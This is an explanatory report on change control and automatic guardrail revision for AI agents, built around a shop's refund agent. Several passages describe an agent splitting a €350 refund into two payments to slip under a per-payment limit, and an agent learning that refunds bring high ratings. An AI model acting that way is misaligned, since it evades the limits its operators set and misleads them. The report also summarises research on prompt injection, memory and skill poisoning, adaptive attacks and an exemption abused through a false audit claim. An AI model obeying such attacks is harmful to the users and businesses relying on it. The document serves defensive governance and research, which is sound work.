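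For hypothetical software that looks for signs of skin cancer in photographs, the *description of modifications* might include retraining on new photographs from the same group of patients and accepting images from another make of camera. The FDA recommends that the description include a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The description should also say how often the changes are expected, whether software makes them automatically, and whether every device gets the same update.

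The *modification protocol* covers data, retraining, performance tests and the release of updates, including how users will learn about them. The manufacturer sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data separate from the training data. If a change fails the tests and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record the result and leave the change out.

The tests compare each new version with the original device as well as the previous one, for the same reason that the shop keeps a frozen baseline. If each of twelve updates lowered the share of cancers found by one percentage point, every update might pass a comparison with the version before it, yet the share would fall from 95% to 83%.

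The *impact assessment* sets out the benefits and risks of each change, including bias against some groups of patients. It also has to cover how the changes affect one another and what happens if the manufacturer makes them all.

A plan can't change the device's intended use. It generally also can't change the device's *indications*, meaning the conditions it addresses and the patients it is for, because the FDA finds it hard to judge in advance whether the device would still be safe. The skin cancer software would need a new application before doctors could use it to assess burns. The manufacturer will probably also have to apply again if it makes a listed change without following the protocol, and it generally has to if it wants to change the plan. Departing from the plan can make a device illegal to sell, and the FDA can seize it or ask a court to stop sales.

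The FDA will consider plans for devices that update themselves and suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries for automatic changes. It notes that these devices are more complex. Most of the plans it had reviewed by the end of 2024 were for machine-learning devices, not agents that write their own notes and tools.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act also distinguishes planned from unplanned changes. Its strictest rules apply to *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper, explains that a *substantial modification* is a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in this assessment, and that either affects compliance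 or alters the intended purpose. The modified system counts as new and needs a new assessment. Under the EU's general guide to product rules, the provider doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that the change doesn't affect.

Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that keeps learning after sale is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, in the initial assessment, and described it in the technical documentation. The learning has to stay within the limits of that assessment. For most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, providers carry out the assessment themselves, so there may be no equivalent of the FDA's prior review of the plan. CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the assessment, and that with a broad definition, fewer later changes require a new assessment.

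In ordinary cases, it is unclear which changes are substantial modifications. In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer uses a high-risk system to rank job applicants, and the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version that is significantly more or less accurate. Whether this is a substantial modification depends on whether the original assessment anticipated such an update. The same question comes up when the retailer retrains the system on the latest twelve months of applications, or lowers the score an applicant needs for the shortlist.

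An update that is harmless by itself can also disrupt other systems. CERRE describes a hospital where one system rates patients' surgical risk, and two others use the rating to advise on anaesthetics and set alarm thresholds. The first system's provider recalibrates it under an approved plan, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. But a high rating now means something different, and the other two systems may receive inputs outside the range their providers tested. A shop could have the same problem if its refund agent relied on a fraud score from another vendor.

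A CERRE paper recommends keeping routine updates outside the rules on substantial modification. It suggests that the EU consider periodic checks on whether many small updates have added up to a large one, but would weigh these checks against their cost. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series that includes the paper. Such companies would benefit from a narrow definition of substantial modification, though CERRE attributes the paper's views to its author alone. The case for periodic checks seems strong for learning agents, because limiting the size of each update doesn't limit their combined effect.

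Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. Providers must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life and check that the system still complies, whether or not anyone has modified it. A provider that relies on Article 43(4) must therefore still check whether its system has changed beyond the planned range through learning.

The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amends the Act, delayed the high-risk rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* reports that the European Commission has announced guidelines on substantial modification and a voluntary monitoring template. On 19 May 2026, the Commission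 published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. These create no new obligations (Ahmadi and Haas, 2026), but they cover agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*.

Annex III does not list handling refunds, so these rules don't bind the shop, though it can use them as a model. If the shop repurposed the agent to rank job applicants, it would become the provider of a high-risk system. A general-purpose agent might start doing such work in pursuit of a broader goal, without anyone assigning it. CERRE argues that the Act's rule on changes of purpose doesn't fit this case well, because the rule was designed for deliberate decisions by people.

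### Do change plans suit general-purpose agents?

A change plan depends on knowing roughly what will change. The best argument for extending such plans to agents is that a company can describe the possible changes without predicting which ones the agent will make. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) develops this idea for agents that handle credit applications. An agent may change only its harness, the software around the model. It can make only certain kinds of edit, using a fixed library, and each edit must pass a fixed admission rule before it takes effect. The provider can put the edit types, the library and the rule into the technical documentation before release, as Article 43(4) requires.

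The system logs every admission and rejection before an edit goes live, and the researchers verified 90 of these logs. This is evidence of good record-keeping, but it doesn't establish whether the admitted edits were safe. The paper also says that American financial supervisors have no template for controlling changes to agents, and offers this design as a candidate.

The first objection to approving changes in advance is that they can combine in too many ways to test. An agent that can switch 30 approved notes on or off has $2^{30}$ possible memories, more than a billion, and notes that are harmless alone may be harmful in pairs. An agent that writes notes in its own words has no fixed set of options. Allowing only a few specific changes, as the FDA prefers, would exclude most of what such an agent learns, and a fixed library would exclude the new tools and procedures that make a general-purpose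 agent useful.

A general-purpose agent also lacks a clear starting point for comparison. The shop can test every new version on past refund requests, but an assistant that might do any office task has no comparable test set. CERRE points out the same problem in law, where a test for substantial modification compares a system with an assessed baseline that general-purpose systems usually don't have. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) says that agentic systems need a process for deciding when a change requires new evidence, but leaves open how technical tests could support that process.

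Change plans therefore look workable for narrow agents and much less so for general ones. A company could get some of the benefit by approving a general-purpose agent one job at a time, with a purpose, test cases and a change plan for each job, and blocking any action outside the approved jobs. The company would lose some flexibility but know what it had approved.

### Changes that vendors make without notice

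A change plan is of little use if the vendor doesn't tell the shop about changes. Legal 500's *Managing AI After Approval* (2026) warns that a vendor may substitute a new model, widen access to customer data or switch on new features after a customer approves the product. Existing contracts may not give the customer adequate notice or a meaningful right to assess the change. The article recommends reviewing these contracts and keeping every change notice with the decision it led to.

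CERRE finds that the AI Act largely doesn't cover how companies in a supply chain should notify each other of modifications. The shop should therefore ask for three things in its contract: advance notice of changes (30 days, say), a description of what has changed, and the right to keep the old version during the notice period. The shop can use hashes to detect changes to its own instructions, but it can't hash a model that runs on the vendor's computers. Instead, it can send the model the same test requests every night and investigate if the answers shift.

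One vendor's update can affect many approvals. Under *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a material change to a shared platform voids the approval of the platform and of every agent that depends on it. A company with twenty agents on one platform would have to reassess all twenty, so it needs to decide in advance which to test first and which to suspend.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which the country's media and technology regulator launched in January 2026 and updated in May, also applies to organisations that use other companies' agents. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework asks them to assess and limit risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical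 controls and processes in place, and enable users to act responsibly, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026). For a shop that rents an agent, these requests imply that someone on its own staff should answer for the agent even after the vendor updates it.

### A change plan for the refund agent

The shop's plan can borrow the FDA's three parts and add limits for emergencies (all details are illustrative).

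| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Scope | Refunds under the current limits, 12 April to 12 October 2026. Owner: head of customer service |
| Changes approved in advance | Notes about products, carriers and order look-ups; new versions of the same vendor's model; clearer wording in the instructions |
| Test | The agent may pay no more than 8 of 400 past requests that staff rightly refused, and must pay at least 360 of 400 that deserved payment |
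| Release | New notes wait for the nightly test. A new model handles 5% of requests for a week before it takes over |
| Failed test | Leave the change out and record the result. After three failures in a row, the owner decides |
| Impact | Daily payments stay below €6,000. Staff check whether some groups of customers get more refusals |
| Outside the plan | Higher limits, new tools or data, another purpose, another vendor's model, weaker controls, changes to this plan |
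| Emergency | Staff approve payments above €50 after an unexplained alarm or unannounced model change. All payments stop after serious harm |
| Quarterly check | Compare the agent with the frozen January baseline and test it on new cases, even if every change passed |

The pass mark of 8 separates good versions from bad ones fairly well. An agent that wrongly pays 1% of bad requests will pass this part of the test about 98% of the time, and one that wrongly pays 4% will pass about 2% of the time. But the agent may propose a slightly different memory every night. If each bad version had an independent 2% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass in 90 nights would be $1 - 0.98^{90}$, or about 84%. Stopping after three failures reduces that chance to about 6%. The shop also has to run the test on a copy of the agent and then delete the copy's memory, or the agent could learn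 the test cases.

The note that refunds bring high ratings is about when to pay, so it falls outside the plan and a staff member would have to approve it. The split refund is harder to stop because the agent could learn it from two notes about which payments went through, each harmless on its own. The nightly test would reveal it only if the cases included a request that was above the limit and that the agent could split.

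## Turning observed failures into revised rules

In late March, version 1 of the shop's refund rule still checks each payment separately. An employee reading a random sample of sessions notices that a customer received €350 as two payments of €175. No alarm had gone off. The shop now has to use this one case to improve the rule.

### From one failure to a draft

Revising a rule starts with the trace, the full record of what the agent read, did and got back. For the split refund, the trace must go back to the day when the guardrail escalated a €350 request and two smaller payments then went through. It must also include the second payment and the agent's memory notes. Someone then has to identify which layer failed, because failures that look similar need different repairs.

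| What the trace shows | What failed | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The guardrail had correct data and allowed the payment | The rule | Rewrite the rule |
| The guardrail had an outdated order total | The data | Repair the feed from the order system |
| The agent acted on a note such as "refunds bring high ratings" | The memory | Delete the note and retest the agent |
| The agent ignored a clear instruction | The form of the rule | Enforce it in code if possible |
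| Staff approved the payment without seeing the earlier one | The review | Show reviewers the whole path |

The split refund has two causes, the rule and the agent's notes. If the shop only deletes the notes, the agent can learn the trick again, so the rule has to change too.

The shop then has to decide what made the payments wrong. The problem was the order's total, not the €175 figure or the fact that there were two payments. A good draft of the revised rule makes the smallest change that fixes this problem.

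### How HARD automates the steps

In *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026) use language models for all of these steps. Their system, HARD (August 2026), doesn't change the agent's model. It revises two parts of the software around the model: the security instructions that the agent reads, and a set of action checks, which are patterns that a program compares with each tool call before the call runs.

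A language model called the router reads each failed run and decides which part to revise. It chooses the action checks only if the trace contains a concrete dangerous call and a pattern could catch similar calls with few false alarms. If its confidence in that choice is below 0.55, it chooses the instructions instead. The grader's notes help the router tell whether the agent recognised the attack. If the agent did and went ahead anyway, it needs an action check; otherwise it needs a better instruction.

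Each part has its own reviser, which receives failures in batches of up to eight so that it can look for what they have in common. The instruction reviser rewrites the whole list each time and is told to merge rules into the smallest set of general principles. The action-check reviser can only add rules. It must first find the call that did the harm, which is usually not the last one because agents often check or clean up afterwards. If it finds that no single call did the harm, it can leave the rules unchanged.

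Ruan and colleagues express the aim as a minimal-change objective:

$$\min_{H'} \Delta(H_t, H') \quad \text{such that } H' \text{ resolves the failures in } \mathcal{F}_t$$

Here $H_t$ is the current software around the model, $H'$ is a candidate revision, $\Delta$ measures how much the two differ, and $\mathcal{F}_t$ is the set of failures from the latest round. The revisers receive the objective only through their prompts. The published algorithm has no step that measures $\Delta$ or rejects a bad revision.

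The team tested HARD on AgentCanary, a benchmark that runs agents through complete tasks in working computer environments. Three of the team's five members also helped create AgentCanary. The attacks fell into four classes: harmful requests from the user, harmful instructions hidden in content the agent reads, poisoned memory, and poisoned skills, which are add-ons that the agent trusts. For each class, HARD learned from half of the tasks and the researchers tested it on the other half, which had between 52 and 83 tasks. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

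The paper's text and its results table give different attack success rates for HARD:

| Attack class | No defence | Best handcrafted defence | HARD, in the text | HARD, in the results table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 66.3% | 36.1% | 15.4% | 12.1% |
| Hidden instructions | 20.5% | 19.2% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Poisoned memory | 63.9% | 36.5% | 6.7% | 13.9% |
| Poisoned skills | 60.5% | 39.5% | 10.2% | 7.4% |

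The first two columns of figures come from the results table, but the paper's text gives a different range for the three handcrafted defences, 13% to 66%. Ruan and colleagues describe the results as averages of four runs in one place and as a single run in another, which may explain the mismatch. HARD is well ahead on either set of figures. But it evolved separately for each class, so the results come from four specialised defences, and a business would need one that handles all four classes.

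The text gives a completion rate of 91.9% to 95.0% on harmless tasks. That test had only 25 tasks, too few to detect a small loss. On tasks with hidden instructions, agents scored below 25% on the user's own job under every defence.

HARD's lead was smaller when the attacks adapted. In one test, the attacker kept the same goal but reworded its request after seeing how the agent responded. These attacks succeeded 26.5% of the time against HARD and 30.1% against the best handcrafted defence, a difference of about three attacks in 83. In another test, the attacker spread its goal over several requests that each looked plausible. These attacks succeeded 12.1% of the time against HARD, 24.1% against the best handcrafted defence, and 4.8% against a version of HARD that revised only the instructions. Ruan and colleagues suggest that full HARD did worse than this version because its action checks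 had handled failures from which the instruction reviser could have learned general principles.

### Too narrow and too broad

Suppose that staff have now found six split refunds, all in two equal payments on the same day. They might draft either of these rules:

```
// Narrow draft
forbid (
  principal == Agent::"refund-agent",
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource is Order
)
when {
  context.amount_cents == context.last_refund_cents &&
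  context.hours_since_last_refund < 24
};

// Broad draft
forbid (
  principal == Agent::"refund-agent",
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource is Order
)
when { context.refunded_so_far_cents > 0 };
```

The narrow draft stops a payment that equals the previous one on the same order and follows it within a day. The broad draft stops every second payment on an order. Suppose, for illustration, that 45 orders get a second payment in a typical week. Of these, 20 complete a split refund and 25 are legitimate, for example because another item in the parcel was broken, each with a total below €200. Of the 20 splits, 12 are equal payments on the same day.

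| Draft | Splits stopped (of 20) | Honest payments stopped (of 25) | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Broad | 20 | 25 | 45 |
| Version 2 (limit on the order's total) | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The narrow draft copies accidental features of the six known cases. It misses a refund of €180 followed by one of €170, which the agent may try once the guardrail has refused two equal payments. It also stops three honest customers who each bought two identical mugs and found both broken. The broad draft catches every split but sends 25 honest customers a week to staff, even when the second payment is only €5. The broad draft is acceptable as an emergency restriction while the shop investigates, but it's a poor permanent rule because the shop never meant to ban second payments.

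Preferring the smallest change doesn't settle which draft to choose. If $\Delta$ counts changed decisions and $\mathcal{F}_t$ contains only the six known cases, the narrow draft is best because it fixes all six and changes the fewest decisions. If $\Delta$ counts edited text, the broad draft looks best because it has only one short condition. The objective works only if the set of failures represents the whole problem and someone also counts the good decisions that a revision would reverse.

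HARD produced both kinds of mistake. In the test with attacks spread over several requests, the version that revised only action checks went from 0 to 97 rules in five rounds. Attack success fell from 36.6% to 23.2% on the tasks it learned from, but only from 28.9% to 26.5% on the held-out tasks. Most of the new rules matched the form of old attacks, so an attacker who expressed the same command differently got past them.

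Changing the reviser produced the overly broad revision. Ruan and colleagues repeated the process on poisoned memory with four different models as the reviser. With GPT-5.5, attack success fell from 63.9% to 20.3%, but the score for completing the user's own task during an attack fell from 57.8% to 7.2%. With the other three models, that score rose to between 74% and 86%. The GPT-5.5 version still completed 94.9% of harmless tasks when there was no attack, so a test on ordinary requests alone would have missed the problem. One possible reason for the overly broad revision is that the revisers received only successful attacks, and no cases in which the defence had been too strict, even though HARD's formal definition of a failure includes poor task performance.

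An exemption can keep a rule from being too broad, but it can also create a loophole. One of HARD's revised instructions exempted authorised security audits. An attacker presented a request as an audit, and the agent complied because nothing verified the claim. If the shop exempts refunds that a manager has approved, the guardrail should check the shop's records for the approval and not rely on what the customer writes.

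### How many failures justify a revision?

HARD can return to the same training tasks every round, but a business sees each request once and learns only afterwards how it turned out. *SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, September 2026) is designed for that situation. After each task, a model reads the trace and the outcome and may revise any of five kinds of text: general safety instructions, verified lessons, step-by-step procedures, lessons about permissions, and the *guard policy*. The guard is a smaller model that labels actions safe or unsafe, and the guard policy tells the agent how to treat those labels.

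The further a change reaches, the more evidence it needs. A single failure, confirmed by the official result, can justify a lesson. A new procedure needs the same failure in at least three separate tasks. The guard policy should change least often, and one wrong verdict from the guard is never enough to change it. A guard that is wrong about 2% of 1,000 weekly requests makes 20 mistakes a week. If the shop reacted to every mistake, it would keep reversing itself, because false alarms would push it to trust the guard less and missed harms would push it to trust the guard more.

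These thresholds are instructions to a model, and the program that validates a proposed change doesn't enforce them because it checks only the change's structure. In the published prompt, the ban on acting on a single guard error is even inside comment marks, although other lines also reserve the guard policy for repeated failures.

One of the system's lessons came from a simulated power cut in the "northern sector" of a city. The agent admitted that it didn't know which power grid this meant, then acted on one anyway. The model that wrote the lesson left out the grid's name and the city. The lesson was that future agents should not change critical infrastructure while they are unsure of the target, and should look for more information or ask the user instead.

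Cheng and colleagues also retrain the guard itself, but much less often. In the main test on a stream of 1,024 tasks, they retrained it once, after the first 512. Retraining penalises the guard more for passing an unsafe action than for flagging a safe one.

| System | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| SafeCoEvo with nothing revised | 28.4% | 43.8% |
| SHE, an earlier system that also revises its safety text | 24.1% | 63.9% |
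| SafeCoEvo, revised text only | 18.0% | 75.2% |
| SafeCoEvo, revised text and retrained guard | 14.0% | 76.1% |

Most of the improvement therefore came from revising the text. Of 300 new tasks, 200 involved attacks. On those, unsafe outcomes fell from 20% with nothing revised to zero, and completed tasks rose from 2% to 88%. On the other 100 tasks, which tested general safety, unsafe outcomes rose from 17% to 23%. A version with a guard retrained on all 1,024 tasks only got back to 17%. So the lessons about attacks carried over to new situations, but those about the agent's own mistakes did not. The weaker result is more relevant to the shop because the refund agent's splits are its own mistakes.

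### Rules kept in memory

Some systems store their revised rules as notes, which a guardrail looks up when a similar case arises. In *AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025), the notes are safety checks filed under the type of action they apply to. For instance, before an agent moves a file, the guardrail may need to check that no file of the same name exists at the destination. Two copies of the same language model, the Analyzer and the Executor, maintain the checks. The Analyzer retrieves the checks for similar actions, then revises them, merges duplicates or adds new ones. The Executor carries out each check, by reasoning or with a tool, and deletes those it classifies as redundant, wrong or likely to block legitimate work.

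With Claude 3.5 Sonnet in both roles, AGrail allowed about 96% of harmless actions on a test of agents that operate a computer. Hidden-instruction attacks never succeeded in that test, and two other classes of attack succeeded at most 5% of the time. However, the system receives no outside report of what went wrong. If the Executor wrongly deletes a useful check, the process may never restore it.

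*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, May 2026) instead starts from users' reports of mistakes. It leaves the original guardrail unchanged and turns the reports into broad written rules that each recommend allowing or refusing something. A broad rule must pass an evidence gate before the guardrail may use it.

Written guidance becomes contradictory because each note generalises from a different case. Suppose a report about a split refund produces the note "Refuse a second payment on the same order", and a report from a customer with two broken lamps produces "Allow a second payment if another item is damaged". A customer who splits a refund may also claim that another item is damaged, and the guardrail's decision may then depend on which note it retrieves. Kim and colleagues warn that a memory that only adds notes collects overlapping rules and comes to depend on the order in which reports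 arrived. Cheng and colleagues give a similar problem with their safety text as one reason for retraining the guard.

LiSA's answer is to rebuild the rules from all past reports at each update. It merges broad rules that overlap and looks for groups of similar cases in which some reports say "allow" and others say "refuse". For those groups it writes narrower local rules. The gain from splitting up a group $z$ is at most

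$$\Pr(Z=z)\,\min\{\eta(z),\, 1-\eta(z)\}$$

where $\Pr(Z=z)$ is the share of all cases that fall into the group and $\eta(z)$ is the share of the group that the guardrail should refuse. Second payments make up 45 of the shop's 1,000 weekly requests, and it should refuse 20 of the 45. The formula gives 0.045 × 0.44, or about 2% of all requests. Any single decision for the whole group therefore gets at least 20 requests a week wrong. For a group in which every case deserves the same answer, the formula gives zero, and there is no reason to write local rules.

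In simulated deployments on three benchmarks, LiSA did better than the unchanged guardrail and earlier memory methods, and the local rules accounted for most of the improvement. But these rules are still text, so when they conflict, the guardrail's model has to select which one applies, given the number of reports for and against each. The shop should therefore use notes only for questions that it can't put into code, such as whether a photo shows real damage.

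### Producing failures before customers do

A company can also create its own failures. Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, build cases from software environments that they can reset after each run, and use them to train a guard. The method (October 2026) works as follows:

1. The system fills in a rule template for a particular tool, such as "each transfer must not exceed $500".
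2. One model writes a request that should lead the agent to break the rule or to comply with it.
3. An agent that has not seen the rule proposes a tool call.
4. The system runs the call and records what happens.
5. A language model and a program that checks the rule each label the call as compliant or violating.

The label describes the call that the agent proposed, because an agent asked to commit a violation may propose something harmless instead. In the test cases, every violation uses a tool that the agent is allowed to use, so the guard can't succeed by learning a list of forbidden tools. The same is true of the refund agent's violations, since they are all payments.

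Shang and colleagues used 698 scenarios to produce training data and another 254 for testing. The guard ran on Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, and went through ten rounds of attack and retraining. On new scenarios of familiar types, the share of attacks that got a violating call past the guard fell from 19.6% to 8.2%, but the share of harmless sessions it blocked rose from 3.6% to 7.5%. When the researchers gave the agent the rules as instructions instead of using a guard, 14.8% of attacks succeeded and the agent refused 8.8% of harmless requests.

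The attacker also kept an archive of successful strategies, which grew from 18 to 25 strategies. Training against the growing archive reduced attack success to 8.2%, compared with 10.8% for a fixed archive. But the guard trained on the fixed archive had already flagged most of the additional blocked attacks for verification. When the researchers counted every such flag as a block, the growing archive no longer had an advantage.

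This method produces only violations of existing rules. Under version 1, a split refund isn't a violation, so the checking program would label both payments compliant and the guard would learn to allow them. The cases also cover only violations that can be detected from a single call and the data available at that moment. Once the shop has version 2, it could generate split refunds as training cases if the data include the order's running total.

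### Failures that nobody reports

All of these methods depend on labels, but from different sources. HARD uses a language model to grade its runs, SafeCoEvo treats the benchmark's official result as the truth, LiSA relies on users, and AGrail relies only on its models' judgement. A business has no official result for most of its agent's work, so SafeCoEvo's results probably overstate what the same system would achieve there.

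Even careful labelling leaves disagreements. Of the 3,311 labelled records that Shang and colleagues published, the checking program gave no verdict on 275 and disagreed with the language model on another 191. In 180 of those 191, the program flagged a violation and the model did not flag one. Nobody has worked out which was right in every case. When the team trained the guard on the program's labels instead of the model's, attack success on familiar types of scenario was 11.4% rather than 8.2%, and wrongful blocks were 6.5% rather than 7.5%. Each run generated its own examples, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

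Kim and colleagues report that LiSA remained robust when 20% of users' labels were wrong. For the shop, missing reports are a bigger problem than wrong ones, because customers rarely report a refund they shouldn't have received. Even if every complaint is accurate, a system that learns from complaints alone will keep loosening the refund rule.

The shop's staff therefore need to look for failures that customers won't report, and to recognise them. A weekly sample of 50 requests has a 64% chance of containing a split, but if staff miss half of the splits they read because each payment is within the limit, the chance of finding one falls to about 40%. If they mark a split as correct, a system that learns from these labels will treat it as an example of what the agent should do.

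## Testing a revised rule before it takes effect

Version 2 of the shop's refund rule stops all six splits that staff found. It could still contradict another rule or cause a *regression*, a case that the old rule set decided correctly and the revised one gets wrong. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that checks for both problems. A language model proposes changes to an agent's rules, and ordinary programs decide whether they take effect.

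### Typed events, conflicts and regressions

VEPA's rules apply to *typed events*. A small language model first turns each action into a record with eight fields:

$$e = (\text{actor, action, data, recipient, purpose, authorization, context, tool})$$

The values come from fixed lists. For example, the sensitivity of data may be "public" or "confidential", and the model enters "unknown" when it can't tell. A rule $r$ has a condition and a decision $d_r$, either "allow" or "refuse". Its *scope* is the set of events that meet the condition. If no rule covers an event, the rule set abstains and something else, such as a language model acting as judge, has to decide.

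Two rules conflict if they give opposite decisions and their scopes overlap:

$$d_r \neq d_{r'} \quad \text{and} \quad \text{Scope}(r) \cap \text{Scope}(r') \neq \emptyset$$

The rules "Refuse a second payment on the same order" and "Allow a second payment if another item is damaged" conflict because both apply to a second payment for another damaged item. The lists of values are finite, so a program can find such an event before it happens. In Cedar, the forbid rule would override the allow rule. VEPA rejects the draft, so the exception has to be written into the refusal rule.

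To define a regression, let $G_\pi(e)$ be the decision of rule set $\pi$ on event $e$, and let $y$ be the correct decision. A revised rule set $\pi$ regresses on the event if

$$G_{\pi_{\text{old}}}(e) = y \quad \text{but} \quad G_{\pi}(e) \neq y$$

Abstaining also counts as a regression. A program can check for conflicts without any data, but it can check for regressions only on events for which someone has recorded the correct decision. The shop needs files of both honest second payments and splits, because the draft that bans all second payments would make no mistakes on the splits alone.

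### Trading repair against regression

After each round of feedback, VEPA sorts the labelled events by whether the current rules got them right. A larger language model then proposes a patch, which can add, delete, rewrite, split or merge rules. A deterministic verifier rejects the patch if a rule refers to a field or value that doesn't exist, or if two rules conflict. If there is a conflict, the verifier also returns the event that exposed it, so the model can avoid the mistake in its next attempt. VEPA evaluates up to 30 patches per update.

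Each patch that passes gets two scores, one for repairing old failures and one for preserving correct decisions. Both use F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a system refuses harmless events or allows harmful ones. VEPA keeps every patch that no other patch beats (together, the *Pareto frontier*) and builds new patches from these, favouring those whose decisions are unusual. It then selects the patch whose weaker score is highest.

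That last step can give regressions too little weight. Suppose the current rules got 20 decisions wrong and 980 right, and treat the scores as the shares of wrong decisions repaired and right decisions preserved. A patch that scores 0.9 on both measures repairs 18 decisions and breaks 98. Another scores 0.8 on repair and 0.99 on preservation, repairing 16 and breaking about 10. VEPA would choose the first patch. It will also rank almost any useful patch above no change, because leaving the rules alone scores zero on repair. A business should instead add up the cost of the decisions that each patch changes, and also keep a list of cases that no revision may get wrong.

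On a mix of three benchmarks, VEPA's updates reversed 3.8% of previously correct decisions. The figure was 8.5% for LiSA and 7.5% for AGrail, the two guardrails that keep their revised rules as notes.

### Where the guarantees begin

VEPA guarantees that its active rules never contradict each other and that the same typed event always gets the same decision from the same rules. These guarantees apply only after a language model has parsed the event. If a fraudster's message causes the parser to record an outside recipient as internal, even a correct rule will produce the wrong decision every time. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest filling more fields directly from trusted systems. The shop could take amounts, dates and order totals from its own records, and use the parser only for what the customer wrote.

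Missing information can also cause errors. The condition "recipient is not external" is true when the recipient is unknown, so an allow rule with this condition would let through events that the parser couldn't interpret, unless the rule also excludes "unknown".

The fixed fields also limit what VEPA can learn. Its conditions can test only whether a value is on a list, so they can't add up two payments. To learn version 2, VEPA would need an existing field for whether a payment takes the order over its limit, and nobody at the shop had a reason to create one before the first split refund. When an agent finds a new strategy, people may have to add a new field before any automatic search can find the right rule.

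### Results on recorded streams

The researchers tested VEPA on recorded agent runs. In each round, the guardrail classified a batch of new events, received the correct answers for half of them, or fewer in some tests, and updated its rules before the next batch. The table shows F1 at the end of the mixed stream.

| Test | VEPA | LiSA | AGrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct feedback | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
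| 10% of labels flipped at random | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| False labels only on hidden-instruction attacks | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Feedback on only 5% of events | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

The scores with correct feedback and with randomly flipped labels cover only the events that VEPA's active rules decided. The competing methods were scored on the same events, but limiting the comparison this way probably favours VEPA. When the three benchmarks were run separately, its rules ended up covering 80% to 89% of events. VEPA also came first in a test on all events, in which a language model decided those the rules didn't cover.

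Removing the verifier reduced F1 by 0.13, while removing the requirement that new rules collect evidence reduced it by only 0.03. The 0.13 drop doesn't separate the harm done by conflicts from the harm done by malformed rules.

A recorded stream, like any replay, can't test how the agent would react to a refusal. The researchers also shuffled the examples, so new kinds of attack didn't appear in the order people would invent them. About half of the examples deserved refusal, while harmful requests are rare in most businesses, so the shop can't work out from an F1 of 0.86 how many honest customers it would turn away. Kim and colleagues, who tested LiSA in a similar way, add that real reports may arrive late, come in clusters or be systematically wrong.

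### How much evidence a rule needs

A rule can pass the verifier and still be wrong about future cases. VEPA therefore has an *evidence gate*, a requirement that a new rule collect enough confirming cases before it can decide anything. For each rule, it counts the labelled cases in the rule's scope that support the decision ($s$) and those that contradict it ($c$). If every error rate $q$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start (a *uniform prior*), then after these cases

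$$q \sim \text{Beta}(1 + c,\; 1 + s)$$

The rule becomes active when an upper bound on $q$ falls below a set limit, and later contradictions can deactivate it. Without contradictions, the probability that the error rate exceeds $x$ is $(1-x)^{s+1}$. To be 95% sure that the rule is wrong less than 10% of the time, the shop needs

$$0.9^{\,s+1} \le 0.05, \quad \text{that is,} \quad s \ge 28$$

If two relevant cases come up each week, collecting 28 takes 14 weeks. One contradiction raises the requirement to 44 supporting cases, which adds eight weeks.

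VEPA's default gate is much looser. It requires only that the median estimate of the error rate be below 5%, which takes 13 clean cases. At that point there is still a 49% chance that the true rate is above 5%, and the 95% upper bound is 19%. Nguyen and colleagues chose the median so that rules could become active on little feedback. LiSA's default gate is looser still and admits a broad rule after about five clean cases.

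Even these counts can be too optimistic. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the gate may count the same cases the language model used to write the rule. They suggest a stricter version that counts only cases the model has not seen or cases that arrive after the rule exists. The more rules are waiting, the more likely it is that a bad one will pass by chance. A rule that is wrong 10% of the time has a 25% chance of getting its first 13 cases right, so out of ten such rules, two or three would pass.

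The gate also doesn't apply to deletions. Once a patch deletes a rule, that rule stops working immediately, however much evidence supported it.

### Rules for rare and severe harms

Waiting for evidence before enforcing a rule can cost more than enforcing a bad one. At the company whose agent pays suppliers, a fraudulent payment loses $5,000 and a staff review costs $8. After one fraud, the company drafts a rule to refuse payments to any supplier whose bank account changed in the last two days. Suppose two payments a week match the rule and all of them are fraudulent. If the company doesn't act on the rule until 28 matching payments have been confirmed as fraud, it loses $140,000 in the meantime. Having staff review those 28 payments before they went out would cost $224.

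The company should therefore make the rule provisional from the first day and send every matching payment to a person for review. With these costs, review pays for itself if more than 0.16% of the matching payments are fraudulent, so one confirmed fraud and a plausible explanation are enough to start. Refusing payments without review makes sense only if more than 80% of them are fraudulent. The company can be 95% sure of that if it reviews 13 matching payments and all of them turn out to be fraudulent. Review also produces better evidence than refusal, because the reviewer can phone the supplier to find out whether the change was real.

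Some harms are too rare for any gate to work. If an agent gets a chance to delete a production database once a year, collecting 28 cases would take 28 years. The decision then has to rest on argument and tests in simulation, and a named person has to take responsibility for it.

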